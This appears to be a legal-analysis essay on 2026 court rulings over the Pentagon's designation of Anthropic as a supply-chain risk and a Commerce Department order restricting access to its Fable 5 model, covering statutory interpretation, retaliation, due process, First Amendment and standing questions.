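The D.C. Circuit judges disagreed about the meaning of "manipulate". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Katsas gave the word a neutral meaning, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". He also gave "deny" its plain meaning of declining to grant or allow something. On his reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude to deny the Pentagon some of its functions when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company meant well, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

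Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because Congress put "manipulate" at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, she took it to mean "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and put them in its contracts. She concluded that Anthropic did not meet the definition, because Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that officials dislike. One published summary of the D.C. Circuit case wrongly reports that she thought Anthropic did meet the definition.

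Section 4713 gives Katsas some support, because its list also includes extracting data, which a supplier can do openly and without malice. But on his reading, every developer of a frontier model "manipulates" its product, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The Secretary then decides who is a risk by deciding which refusals matter. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, makes a similar complaint.

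Henderson's reading also fits better with the Pentagon's other powers. The military can already decline to buy from a supplier whose terms it dislikes, so it hardly needs a law against sabotage to do that. The government answers that not buying Claude would still leave it in products that other contractors supply. When Lin heard this argument, she replied that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned it and that the ordinary rules for suspending contractors already restrict subcontracts.

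### The same episodes, weighed differently

If the definitions explained everything, the two courts would have described the facts in much the same way. They did not.

In one episode, an Anthropic executive asked about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to media reports that Anthropic put into the record, the company raised the matter with Palantir, a contractor, and the operation was the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Lin noted that Anthropic had done nothing to stop the use, that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection, and that the record did not show what the executive had asked. The D.C. Circuit majority described a dispute that left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

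Government users had also complained that Claude refused their requests. Lin examined a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the version for national security customers. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and she found no sign that anyone there thought the company had acted badly. Katsas and Rao gave more weight to the fact that Claude had refused government users more than once.

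The most technical disagreement was over how much control Anthropic keeps over a model after delivery. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude in the middle of a battle. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not contest in San Francisco, that it cannot access, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Government lawyers then argued that a future version could contain hidden changes. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it. Katsas was less reassured, writing that the department cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber" and so would have to keep accepting new models that Anthropic had shaped.

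The definitions can explain part of the disagreement. Anthropic's open refusal is poor evidence that it might secretly sabotage a military system, which was Lin's question, but very good evidence that it might limit what the system does, which was Katsas's.

But both laws, in identical words, require the official to find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Lin found that Hegseth had recited the phrase without considering any alternative. She also objected that Michael wrote the risk assessment while negotiating the contract, although Pentagon rules assign the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. In Washington, Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority thought Hegseth was entitled to make "a clean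 break" and avoid a slow inquiry into how each contractor used the model.

The records also differed somewhat. Almost everything the government showed Lin dated from March 2 or 3 or came from the lawsuit. Under section 4713, the Pentagon later received Anthropic's objections and rejected them in June, so the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a decision that officials had at least considered twice.

The remaining difference between the rulings is mostly about deference. CCIA quotes the majority as saying that national security assessments call for "more deference", an approach familiar from *Egan*. Lin agreed that she owed the government deference, but wrote that even "maximum deference" could not help when it had no articulable reason to expect sabotage. Katsas mostly considered whether the Pentagon's reason was good enough, while Lin also considered whether it was the real one. Hegseth had announced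 the result on a Friday, and Michael supplied the reasons on the Monday. The government also changed its account of the danger during the lawsuit, and there was the friendly email of March 4. Lin thought the security rationale was a pretext, so she had little reason to defer to it.

### Did Hegseth punish Anthropic for speaking?

AEI, a Washington think tank, attributed the courts' split in the spring partly to the different statutes. That difference cannot explain their disagreement over free speech, because the same First Amendment applies in both courts.

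To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government did something that would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that action. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted anyway.

Lin had unusually direct evidence of motive. Trump had called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth had accused it of "a master class in arrogance". Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen. Government lawyers said the Pentagon would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe them, because the restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a threat. She also noted that the lawyers now feared hidden changes whatever contract Anthropic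 signed, in which case accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company.

At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, and he would not answer yes or no.

The D.C. Circuit majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that this speech had not caused the exclusion. In the majority's view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential".

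The rulings are easier to reconcile given that the courts were judging different actions. Lin considered the President's post, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation together, and a boycott of a company's entire private business is hard to see as anything but punishment. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from Pentagon work, which has an obvious motive unrelated to speech. But the judges still disagree about Hegseth's motive. Lin held that the section 3252 designation was also retaliatory, and Hegseth made it on the same day as the designation before the D.C. Circuit, for largely the same reasons.

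He may well have had both motives. If so, the result depends on who has to prove what, and Lin required the government to show that it would have acted even without the bad motive.

Differences between the statutes explain why the courts disagreed about what a supply chain risk is, and differences between the records explain a little more. The disagreements about speech, alternatives and urgency come mainly from how readily each court believed the Pentagon. Lawyers on both sides of a future AI case will be able to quote these rulings, but the D.C. Circuit's opinion carries more weight because it binds trial judges in Washington, while Lin's binds no other court.

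### A hearing before the decision or after it

Urgency matters most in due process analysis. A judge first asks whether the company has lost any liberty or property that the Constitution protects. If it has, she decides what hearing it should get by weighing the size of the loss, the chance that officials will make a mistake without more procedure, and the burden that more procedure would place on the government.

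Lin found that Anthropic had lost liberty under a doctrine called "stigma-plus", which requires a damaging official label together with the loss of a legal right. In 1971 the Supreme Court applied the idea to a law that let officials post notices naming people as excessive drinkers and forbid shops to sell them liquor. Anthropic had been labeled an "adversary" and had lost the right to compete for federal work.

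Officials can act before a hearing in an emergency, such as when they freeze the money of a suspected terrorist group that would move it if warned. Lin saw no comparable need here and thought a warning would have done some good. Given one, Anthropic could have corrected Michael's belief that it could shut Claude down remotely.

She relied on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier. In that case, the Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of Chinese military companies. The court held that officials must first disclose their unclassified evidence and let the company answer it, unless they specifically show urgency.

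In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon needed to move quickly and could therefore give notice after its decision. The Pentagon sent its supporting materials on March 19, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3. MLex reported that Anthropic complained that it had not learned sooner that he had reaffirmed the designation.

TechNet (2026) and other trade associations argued in a brief that the Pentagon had not followed Section 4713's own rule about advance notice. The majority held that any such error was harmless because Anthropic had since made its case to the Pentagon and failed, so it could not show that an earlier chance would have helped.

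That reasoning makes some practical sense, because sending the case back would only have produced the same argument before the same official. But it also rewards him for acting first. Once he has publicly committed himself, he is less likely to change his mind, and his later refusal then counts as proof that a hearing would have made no difference. Lin rejected a similar argument about the steps Hegseth had skipped under section 3252, writing that his commitment to his course did not rule out a different decision on fuller information.

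### What due process would require of a 90-minute order

Suppose Anthropic had gone to court on due process grounds over the 90-minute demand of June 12 and the letter that followed it.

A due process challenge to the June order would have had trouble at the start. Lin's stigma-plus reasoning fits the order badly, because Lutnick wrote privately and did not officially label the company an enemy. Anthropic would probably have had to argue that it had a property right in its existing contracts, a question Lin did not need to decide.

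The government would also have had a much stronger claim of emergency in June than it had in March. By March, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had gone on for months, and the department gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude. In June, officials were reacting to a jailbreak that Amazon had reported the evening before. If the danger was as serious as they said, even a few hours' delay mattered, and even Lin's approach would probably have let them act before hearing from the company.

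The Constitution sets no minimum time, so the short deadline alone would not have been unlawful. The caller's failure to give details is harder to excuse. Explaining the problem takes a few sentences, and a company needs that explanation to point out a mistake. Anthropic's later comparison with less capable models was such an argument. Officials might have rejected it, but they should have heard it within days.

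Both rulings support a prompt chance to respond after an emergency order, but it is difficult to say how prompt it should be. Anthropic learned of the Pentagon's designation on March 4, received the supporting materials 15 days later, and waited until June for an answer. If Commerce had followed that timetable, it would have sent its evidence just before lifting its 18-day order and would not have had to answer until September.

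Anthropic could reply that the June order did more damage each day, since it took a product away from the public as well as from one buyer, and that a larger loss justifies a faster hearing. That follows from how judges weigh such claims, but neither court has applied it to an AI model. Even a win might not have restored access. In Hesai's case, the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the Pentagon but left the company on the list in the meantime.

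### The claim that Lin rejected

In San Francisco, Anthropic completely lost one claim, its argument based on *Youngstown* that the President had violated the separation of powers by ordering every agency to stop using its technology.

Lin rejected this for a fairly narrow reason. Anthropic said that no statute and no part of the Constitution authorised the order, but it cited four procurement statutes only as examples and did not claim that Trump had broken any particular one. Under *Dalton*, even a claim that he had broken a statute would not have been a constitutional claim. Anthropic therefore had to show that Trump had clearly exceeded "any background constitutional authority" of his own, and Lin held that a passing reference to Congress's power of the purse did not show this.

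She still blocked, on free speech and due process grounds, the agencies from carrying out the same order, so losing this claim did Anthropic little harm. She did not hold that a President may blacklist a company.

The facts also made *Youngstown* hard to use as a precedent. Truman seized private steel mills, whereas Trump was telling his own subordinates what to buy, and a President has a more natural claim to manage the executive branch. The case would be much closer to *Youngstown* if a President ordered a company to withdraw a model from the public without citing any law. A challenger would still need to argue in detail that the Constitution gives him no such power.

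### Buying a model and controlling who else may use it

Both lawsuits were about what the government buys, and it has long had wide freedom to choose its suppliers. Judges also give it more room to react to speech by its employees and contractors than to speech by other people, because an employer or customer needs to get work done. They balance that need against the speaker's rights under a test named after the 1968 case *Pickering*.

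Lin refused to apply *Pickering*. She wrote that the government had done much more than end a contract, because it had permanently barred Anthropic from every agency and told private companies to stop dealing with it. She called this an exercise of sovereign power, the power to regulate people rather than to choose whom to do business with. She added that Anthropic would have won under *Pickering* anyway.

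Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the boycott and argued that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote. Lin answered that Hegseth had never withdrawn it, and that the Pentagon could enforce the boycott quietly by declining to renew contracts.

The June order was regulation from the start. Lutnick was deciding whether a Toronto law firm could use Fable 5, not whether the Commerce Department would. The D.C. Circuit's ruling therefore helps the government less than it appears to. When the Pentagon stops using a supplier entirely, it bears much of the burden itself, so it has some reason to be careful. In June, the burden fell on Anthropic's customers, who had no part in the decision.

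But courts also defer on national security outside purchasing. Katsas had already given officials extra deference in the Changji case, which was about exports. And because Congress excluded export controls from APA review, a company challenging one could not easily use Lin's findings about missing alternatives and contrived reasons, most of which she made under the APA. Officials normally have more freedom as buyers than as regulators, but for frontier models that exclusion may give them more freedom as regulators.

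The retaliation claim is the part of Lin's ruling that applies best to other cases. ECRA probably does not exclude it, because it is a constitutional claim. It also concerns what a company's executives say in public, so it would apply even if a court decided that a model's answers are not speech.

In June, however, the evidence for it was much thinner. Lutnick gave a security reason and, as far as the published text shows, did not mention the company's opinions. The government had also been working with Anthropic on Mythos since April, which suggests officials were willing to separate the two disputes. But Lutnick and his department were already defendants in Lin's court when he wrote the letter. Her injunction did not prevent him from sending it, because she had blocked only the actions of February and March and left the defendants free to take other lawful steps.

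### The appeals

Lin made her ruling final on August 27 and refused the government's request for a seven-day pause. *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) points out that she had no power over the designation under section 4713. Anthropic therefore won that case but remained shut out of Pentagon work.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the section 4713 case. The judges had not decided by mid-November. Courts of appeals grant few such requests, though a divided panel and a new reading of the statute improve the odds a little.

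The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from San Francisco, has not yet taken a position. The government appealed Lin's March injunction on April 2, then asked the court to wait for the D.C. Circuit. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the government must tell the Ninth Circuit what it wants within 21 days of the end of the D.C. Circuit case, and the appeal was still open in October. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about retaliation, two appeals courts would have reached opposite conclusions about why Hegseth acted, and the Supreme Court would be more likely to take the dispute.

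## Whether restricting a model restricts speech

A challenger who could show that the June order restricted speech would be in a much better position than one arguing about the word "export". ECRA probably leaves constitutional claims open, so a judge could hear a First Amendment challenge in full and ask the government for its reasons and evidence.

Courts also defer less to the government when they think speech is involved, though the difference can be small. *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), which five advocacy groups filed in support of Anthropic in the Pentagon case, cites *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) on this point. In *Holder*, the Supreme Court reviewed a law against helping terrorist groups and refused to apply a more lenient test merely because the law served national security. The government won anyway, because the justices accepted officials' judgment that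 even training such groups in peaceful methods would help them commit violence.

Whether restricting a model restricts speech has little to do with retaliation. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public statements, which would be unlawful even if nothing Claude writes were speech. But if the First Amendment protects access to Claude, officials need a good reason to cut off that access even when they aren't retaliating against the company.

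### Levels of scrutiny and prior restraint

Most laws only have to be a reasonable way of pursuing a legitimate aim. A law that restricts speech has to pass a harder test, and how hard depends on whether it targets what people say.

If the law is content-neutral, meaning that its purpose has nothing to do with the message, judges apply intermediate scrutiny. The government must show that it has an important interest and that the law doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. This test comes from a 1968 case in which the Supreme Court upheld David O'Brien's conviction for burning his draft card in protest. The government needed the cards to run the draft, regardless of O'Brien's message. If a law singles out speech for its content, judges apply strict scrutiny. The government must then show that it has a compelling interest and that nothing less restrictive would work, so it usually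 loses.

A prior restraint is a ban or licence requirement that applies before anyone speaks. Judges presume it is unconstitutional because it lets officials suppress speech without proving that the speech does harm. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court said that a licensing scheme needs a short, fixed time limit and prompt review by a judge, and that the censor must go to court and prove its case. National security can justify a restraint without those safeguards, but only in extreme cases. When the government tried to stop newspapers printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

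### The encryption cases

In the 1990s, US officials worried that strong encryption would let foreign governments and terrorists hide their messages from American intelligence. Exporters of encryption software needed a licence, at first from the State Department and, from the end of 1996, mostly from the Commerce Department. Under Commerce's rules, posting a program on the internet could count as an export, but printing it in a book did not. Three people challenged these controls, and each got a different answer.

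Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department in 1994 about *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that included the source code of several encryption programs. The department said he could export the book freely, but then told him that a diskette containing the same code was a munition.

In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the government in a challenge to export controls on a diskette of encryption code. A statute barred Karn's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, but both sides agreed that he could still bring constitutional claims. Richey assumed that the code was speech and found the control content-neutral, because officials were concerned about secret messages and not about any idea in the code. Karn argued that restricting the diskette was pointless because the same programs were already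 available abroad. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy judgment, which he would not scrutinise. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 after the rules had changed, so his ruling has little formal weight. It still shows that a judge can assume a control restricts speech and then defer so heavily to the executive that the assumption doesn't affect the outcome.

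Daniel Bernstein did better. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the code, a set of instructions in English and even an academic paper about the method. (It dropped its claim over the paper after he sued.)

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held by two votes to one that the export licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations. Commerce could refuse a licence whenever it thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which she considered hardly any limit at all. An application could wait indefinitely once officials referred it to the President, and the regulations allowed no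 judicial review of a final refusal. She emphasised that the ruling was narrow and that much software is not expressive.

That opinion is no longer law, because the court withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Before they did, Commerce relaxed its rules on publicly available source code. Bernstein challenged the new rules too. The technology news site LWN reported that Judge Marilyn Patel dismissed his claims against Commerce in July 2003 because he could not show that anyone would enforce the rules against him. She dismissed his remaining claims that October, relying on a government lawyer's assurances. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, quoted her as saying he could return if he faced a "concrete threat of enforcement".

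Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but might need one for the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held unanimously that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges thought that what the code can do matters later, when a court weighs the government's interest. They wrote that national security can outweigh free speech, but that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural". They sent the case back for a trial judge to consider the export rules, which had since been relaxed.

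*Junger* is the only appeals court ruling of the three that still stands. EFF, a digital rights group that fought the encryption controls, says those cases helped establish that "code is speech" and argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns. That is a broad reading of one surviving decision, in which the court did not decide who would ultimately win.

The cases also fit hosted access imperfectly. Bernstein wrote Snuffle's source code for other people to read. Nobody can read a model's weights, and the engineer in Toronto never receives them. The Ninth Circuit expressed no view even on object code.

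She does receive an explanation in English and a short, readable program. These closely resemble Bernstein's instructions and source code, with the important difference that Bernstein wrote his own.

### Is training a model like editing a newspaper?

Anthropic could claim that the speech is its own, because its employees decide what the model learns and how it should answer. The best precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, even if it uses an algorithm to do so. She did not decide whether this applies to a feed that responds only to what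 users click on.

The FIRE brief applies this to Claude. Anthropic writes out a set of principles, trains the model to judge its own answers against them, and makes it refuse some requests altogether. The brief cites a 2025 ruling in which the Ninth Circuit compared algorithms that follow human editorial directions to traditional media with human editors. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, makes a similar argument about companies' choices of training data and guardrails. (He now works for NetChoice, one of the trade groups that brought *Moody*.)

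Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the best objection in her separate *Moody* opinion. She asked whether a platform's owners would still be making an expressive choice if they told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts qualified. She wrote that technology may "attenuate the connection" between what a platform does and a human being's right to decide which ideas deserve expression. The connection is even weaker when a model writes the text itself. Anthropic's staff decided that Claude should be honest and should not help build weapons, but they made no decision about the bug in the engineer's code.

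The speech claim would be much stronger against an order telling Anthropic what Claude must answer or refuse. Lutnick left Anthropic free to train Fable 5 as it liked and restricted only who could use it. That doesn't defeat the claim, because an order barring foreigners from buying a newspaper would also restrict its publisher. Fletcher made this point in *Bernstein*, writing that the right at issue was Bernstein's right to speak, not foreigners' right to hear him.

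### What courts have said about chatbots

Another claim is that each answer a model gives is somebody's speech. The leading case so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A Florida mother sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with its chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her suit and compared the chatbot to characters in video games.

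On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. Courthouse News quotes her as writing that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind chatbots). She was "not prepared to hold" that such words were speech. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls this a "punt", which is more accurate than some accounts that treat it as a ruling that chatbot output is not speech. The case settled in early 2026, before an appeals court could consider the question.

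Other courts have not resolved the question either. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts Conway's scepticism with a Georgia state ruling that suggested a chatbot's output could be expressive. In October 2026, a widow was contesting OpenAI's First Amendment defence in federal court, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. She says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University in which her husband died.

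An August 2026 ruling from San Jose, in a case against several large technology companies, could cause AI developers a different problem. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which is hostile to the ruling, reports that the judge protected companies' decisions to block speech but not their decisions to recommend it. If judges treated chatbots the same way, the Constitution might protect Claude's refusals better than its answers. Protection for refusals would be little use to a company if officials had stopped its model from answering.

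Supporters of speech protection say that Conway's approach would give officials too much power. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warns that the approach could give the government almost unlimited control over what AI systems tell people. At a congressional briefing in September, Megan Iorio of the privacy group EPIC took a middle position, saying that some of what developers do is expressive (transcript in NetCaucus, 2026).

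Iorio's position seems the most likely to last. *Garcia* was also a claim for damages after a death. A judge could let parents sue over a defective product without accepting that officials may require people to have a license to ask it questions.

### Readers and writers

Users have a claim of their own, because the Constitution protects a right to receive information. This claim avoids the question of who is speaking. The best precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). The Post Office held "communist political propaganda" mailed from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it, and the Supreme Court struck down the scheme because it burdened the American reader. The ruling didn't depend on whether the foreign publisher had any rights, so users arguably have a claim even though Claude has none. Even Conway let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive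 the chatbot's "speech", as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports.

The main difficulty is that almost any activity can provide information. In *Zemel v. Rusk*, decided the same year as *Lamont*, the Supreme Court upheld the government's refusal to let a man visit Cuba to see conditions there for himself. The Court treated the refusal as a limit on action, not speech. A government lawyer would argue that running a prompt through Fable 5 is more like visiting Cuba than reading a magazine.

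The claim also depends on who the user is. Foreigners living in the United States have free speech rights, but the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad do not. The engineer could therefore make the claim in San Francisco but probably not in Toronto. American customers could also make it if a court held the order responsible for Anthropic's shutdown.

Users also write with these models, so officials who take a model away interfere with the reports, programs or campaign leaflets people were using it to produce. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink, so the First Amendment can protect the means of producing speech as well as the speech. But that tax singled out the press, and newspapers must still obey ordinary building regulations when they put up a printing plant. A model that people use for spreadsheets, legal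 research and hacking looks more like a general-purpose tool than like newsprint.

The government could add that people can write without Fable 5, and that Anthropic's older models remained available in June. Fletcher rejected a similar argument in *Bernstein*, remarking that the government could not justify censoring economists who use equations by pointing out that Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without them. Her answer works well against a prior restraint, but courts applying intermediate scrutiny do consider the remaining alternatives, as Richey did in *Karn* when he noted that people could still spread information about cryptography in other ways.

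This claim seems the weakest of the four on its own, because many ordinary regulations make some tool harder to get. The right to receive information is probably the strongest claim against an order like Lutnick's, because it directly concerns access and doesn't depend on finding a human author for each answer.

### "What it does"

The government generally answers all four claims by saying that it regulates what a tool does, not what anyone says with it. Officials also took this position in Bernstein's case, where the National Security Agency recommended controlling encryption software "solely on the basis of what it does", whatever ideas it might contain. Judge Thomas Nelson, who dissented, agreed that most people who export encryption code want to keep messages secret, not discuss mathematics.

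Fletcher rejected the argument that "even one drop of 'direct functionality'" cancels the protection that expression would otherwise have. She observed that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this would not entitle the government to license speech. The Sixth Circuit's approach in *Junger* is more useful for AI because it considers the code's function without treating it as decisive.

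How well the government's answer works depends on what the model is doing. Fable 5 can act as an agent, running commands on other computers. If a user directs it to break into a hospital's network, the break-in is conduct, and an official who stops it is not censoring speech. When the engineer in Toronto asks why her code fails, however, the model only sends her text. If officials fear what she will learn from that text, they are concerned with its content. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the government also said it was regulating conduct, but the justices applied a more demanding test because the plaintiffs would have broken the law by communicating a message.

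### Testing three kinds of restriction

If a court agreed that using a model involves at least some protected speech, a licence requirement for all foreign users would have most of the faults that Fletcher found in the encryption rules. Lutnick gave no end date and published no criteria for granting a licence. ECRA also excludes ordinary judicial review, which helps the government against a statutory challenge but would count against it under *Freedman*.

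The government would do better to describe the order as a content-neutral control on a product, as in *Karn*. Lutnick restricted users by nationality and didn't mention any topic or opinion. A judge who accepted this would apply intermediate scrutiny, as the Supreme Court did to the TikTok law. The order's main weakness would then be its breadth, because it covered a Canadian drafting a contract as well as a Russian officer looking for a way into a power station. Under *Junger*, the government would also need evidence that the danger was real.

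The speech problem could help a challenger even without a constitutional ruling, because judges prefer to interpret laws to avoid constitutional doubts. In 1978 the Ninth Circuit read the arms export rules on technical data narrowly for this reason, and the State Department later adopted its reading. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that the exemptions for published software and informational materials already reflect free speech values. A judge worried about requiring licenses for questions and answers could decide that "export" doesn't include answering a prompt, though a better reading of the statute might not be enough to win under ultra vires review.

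A ban on one dangerous capability, such as writing working attack code, would not affect most users. But it defines the forbidden output by its content and might require Anthropic to retrain the model, so it invites strict scrutiny and strengthens the developer's claim. The government would have a compelling interest in preventing attacks on targets such as hospitals and power stations. It also has an imperfect precedent in *The Progressive*, a 1979 case in which a judge temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

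Whether a restriction survived a First Amendment challenge would depend largely on its drafting. In July 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology, which produces fake nude images of real people. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns such apps but calls the law badly drafted and overbroad. A ban on attack code could also be overbroad, because defenders use such code to prove that a flaw is real and to test a repair. An order that covered only working attacks on systems the user had no permission to test would have a good chance of surviving.

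A full shutdown restricts the most speech, since it takes the model away from every American user. It may still be content-neutral, because it applies regardless of what users ask. The government would have to explain why it could not have blocked only the dangerous requests, as Anthropic's new classifier later did. On the first day, officials could reasonably answer that nobody had a working fix and the danger might be serious. Once Anthropic had built and tested a fix, they would need a new reason to keep the model offline.

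## Whether a court can rule before the dispute is over

No judge has decided whether the June order restricted speech or whether it was lawful. An Anthropic customer sued over the order, but Commerce withdrew it a week later and the customer dropped the case.

### The customer that sued

Legion LegalTech makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers that depends on Anthropic's models. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) describes it as an American company based in San Jose, with Canadian developers who work from Canada. Legion sued in the federal trial court in Washington on Tuesday, June 23. Some news reports date the filing to Monday, June 22, but *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (Mealey's, 2026) also gives June 23, though it wrongly calls Legion Canadian.

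Legion argued that the order went beyond ECRA, IEEPA and the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick had cited only export law, so Legion's lawyers may have included IEEPA to stop the government from invoking emergency powers later. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that they also argued that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, and that every frontier model can review code for flaws. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction in the meantime.

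In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and said that it could not regain competitive ground lost during a suspension. The word "existential" matters legally because judges in Washington don't normally treat lost money as irreparable harm unless the loss "threatens the very existence" of the business, a test the D.C. Circuit set in *Wisconsin Gas Co. v. FERC* (1985). Legion could also argue that it could not recover the money, because the federal government is generally immune from such damages claims.

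Legion, which is based in San Jose, probably hurt its chances by suing in Washington when it could have sued in Northern California. Trial judges in Washington must follow the D.C. Circuit's FedEx and Changji rulings, which allow only narrow review of statutory claims against export controls, and all the claims MLex lists are statutory. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, later said the case was about whether an agency can cut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That sounds more like a due process claim, which would have been easier to get before a judge.

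The government has 60 days to answer a lawsuit, so its answer was not due before the order ended. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, and by July 31 its lawyers were discussing the dismissal in the press, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### Who cut Legion off?

A judge would have asked whether Legion had standing before considering whether the order was lawful. To have standing, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a favourable ruling would probably remedy it. Losing its engineers' main tool is clearly an injury. Causation is harder to show, because Lutnick sent his letter to Anthropic, and Anthropic itself switched off Fable 5.

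The government could reasonably have cited *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976). The tax authorities had given hospitals favourable tax status only if they treated as many poor patients as they could afford to, but later dropped that condition. Patients whom hospitals had turned away sued, and lost because the hospitals might have turned them away under the old rule too.

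A plaintiff has a better case when the government leaves the middleman little choice. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court distinguished between harm caused by a third party's "independent action" and harm that an official causes through a "determinative or coercive effect upon the action of someone else". Legion's lawyers seem to have written their complaint with this test in mind. TechRadar quotes them as saying that Anthropic "took no independent action" to restrict Legion and complied "under threat of enforcement consequences".

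The argument is easy for the Canadian developers because Lutnick's letter forbade Anthropic to serve them without a licence. Anthropic would have had to cut them off even if it could verify every user's identity perfectly. This makes Legion a better plaintiff than a company whose staff are all American.

An all-American customer would have to argue that the shutdown was a predictable result of the order. *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025) supports this kind of argument. In that case, fuel producers challenged the approval of California rules that pushed carmakers towards electric vehicles. The rules did not regulate the fuel producers, but the Supreme Court let them sue because selling more electric cars predictably means selling less petrol.

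The government might answer that Anthropic could have applied for licences, or asked customers to declare their citizenship and trusted the answers. Few companies would rely on such declarations when each mistake might be a separate violation. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* describes the shutdown as voluntary only "in a manner of speaking", and most judges would probably agree. The government's opponents would have a weaker argument as time passed, though. If a similar order lasted six months and the provider still had no identity check, a judge could fairly ask whether the provider was now choosing to keep Americans out.

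Events also suggest that a ruling would have helped Legion, since Anthropic brought Fable 5 back the day after Lutnick withdrew the order. The evidence is weaker for Mythos 5, because many partners still could not use it after the legal restriction ended.

### Eighteen days against the court calendar

The first two rows of the table are the closest American precedents for a fast challenge to a national security order against a business.

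| Dispute | Time before the challenger sued | Ruling on whether to suspend the action | Later ruling on whether it was lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure, 1952 | Hours | Refused the next day, granted after three weeks | Supreme Court, 55 days after the seizure |
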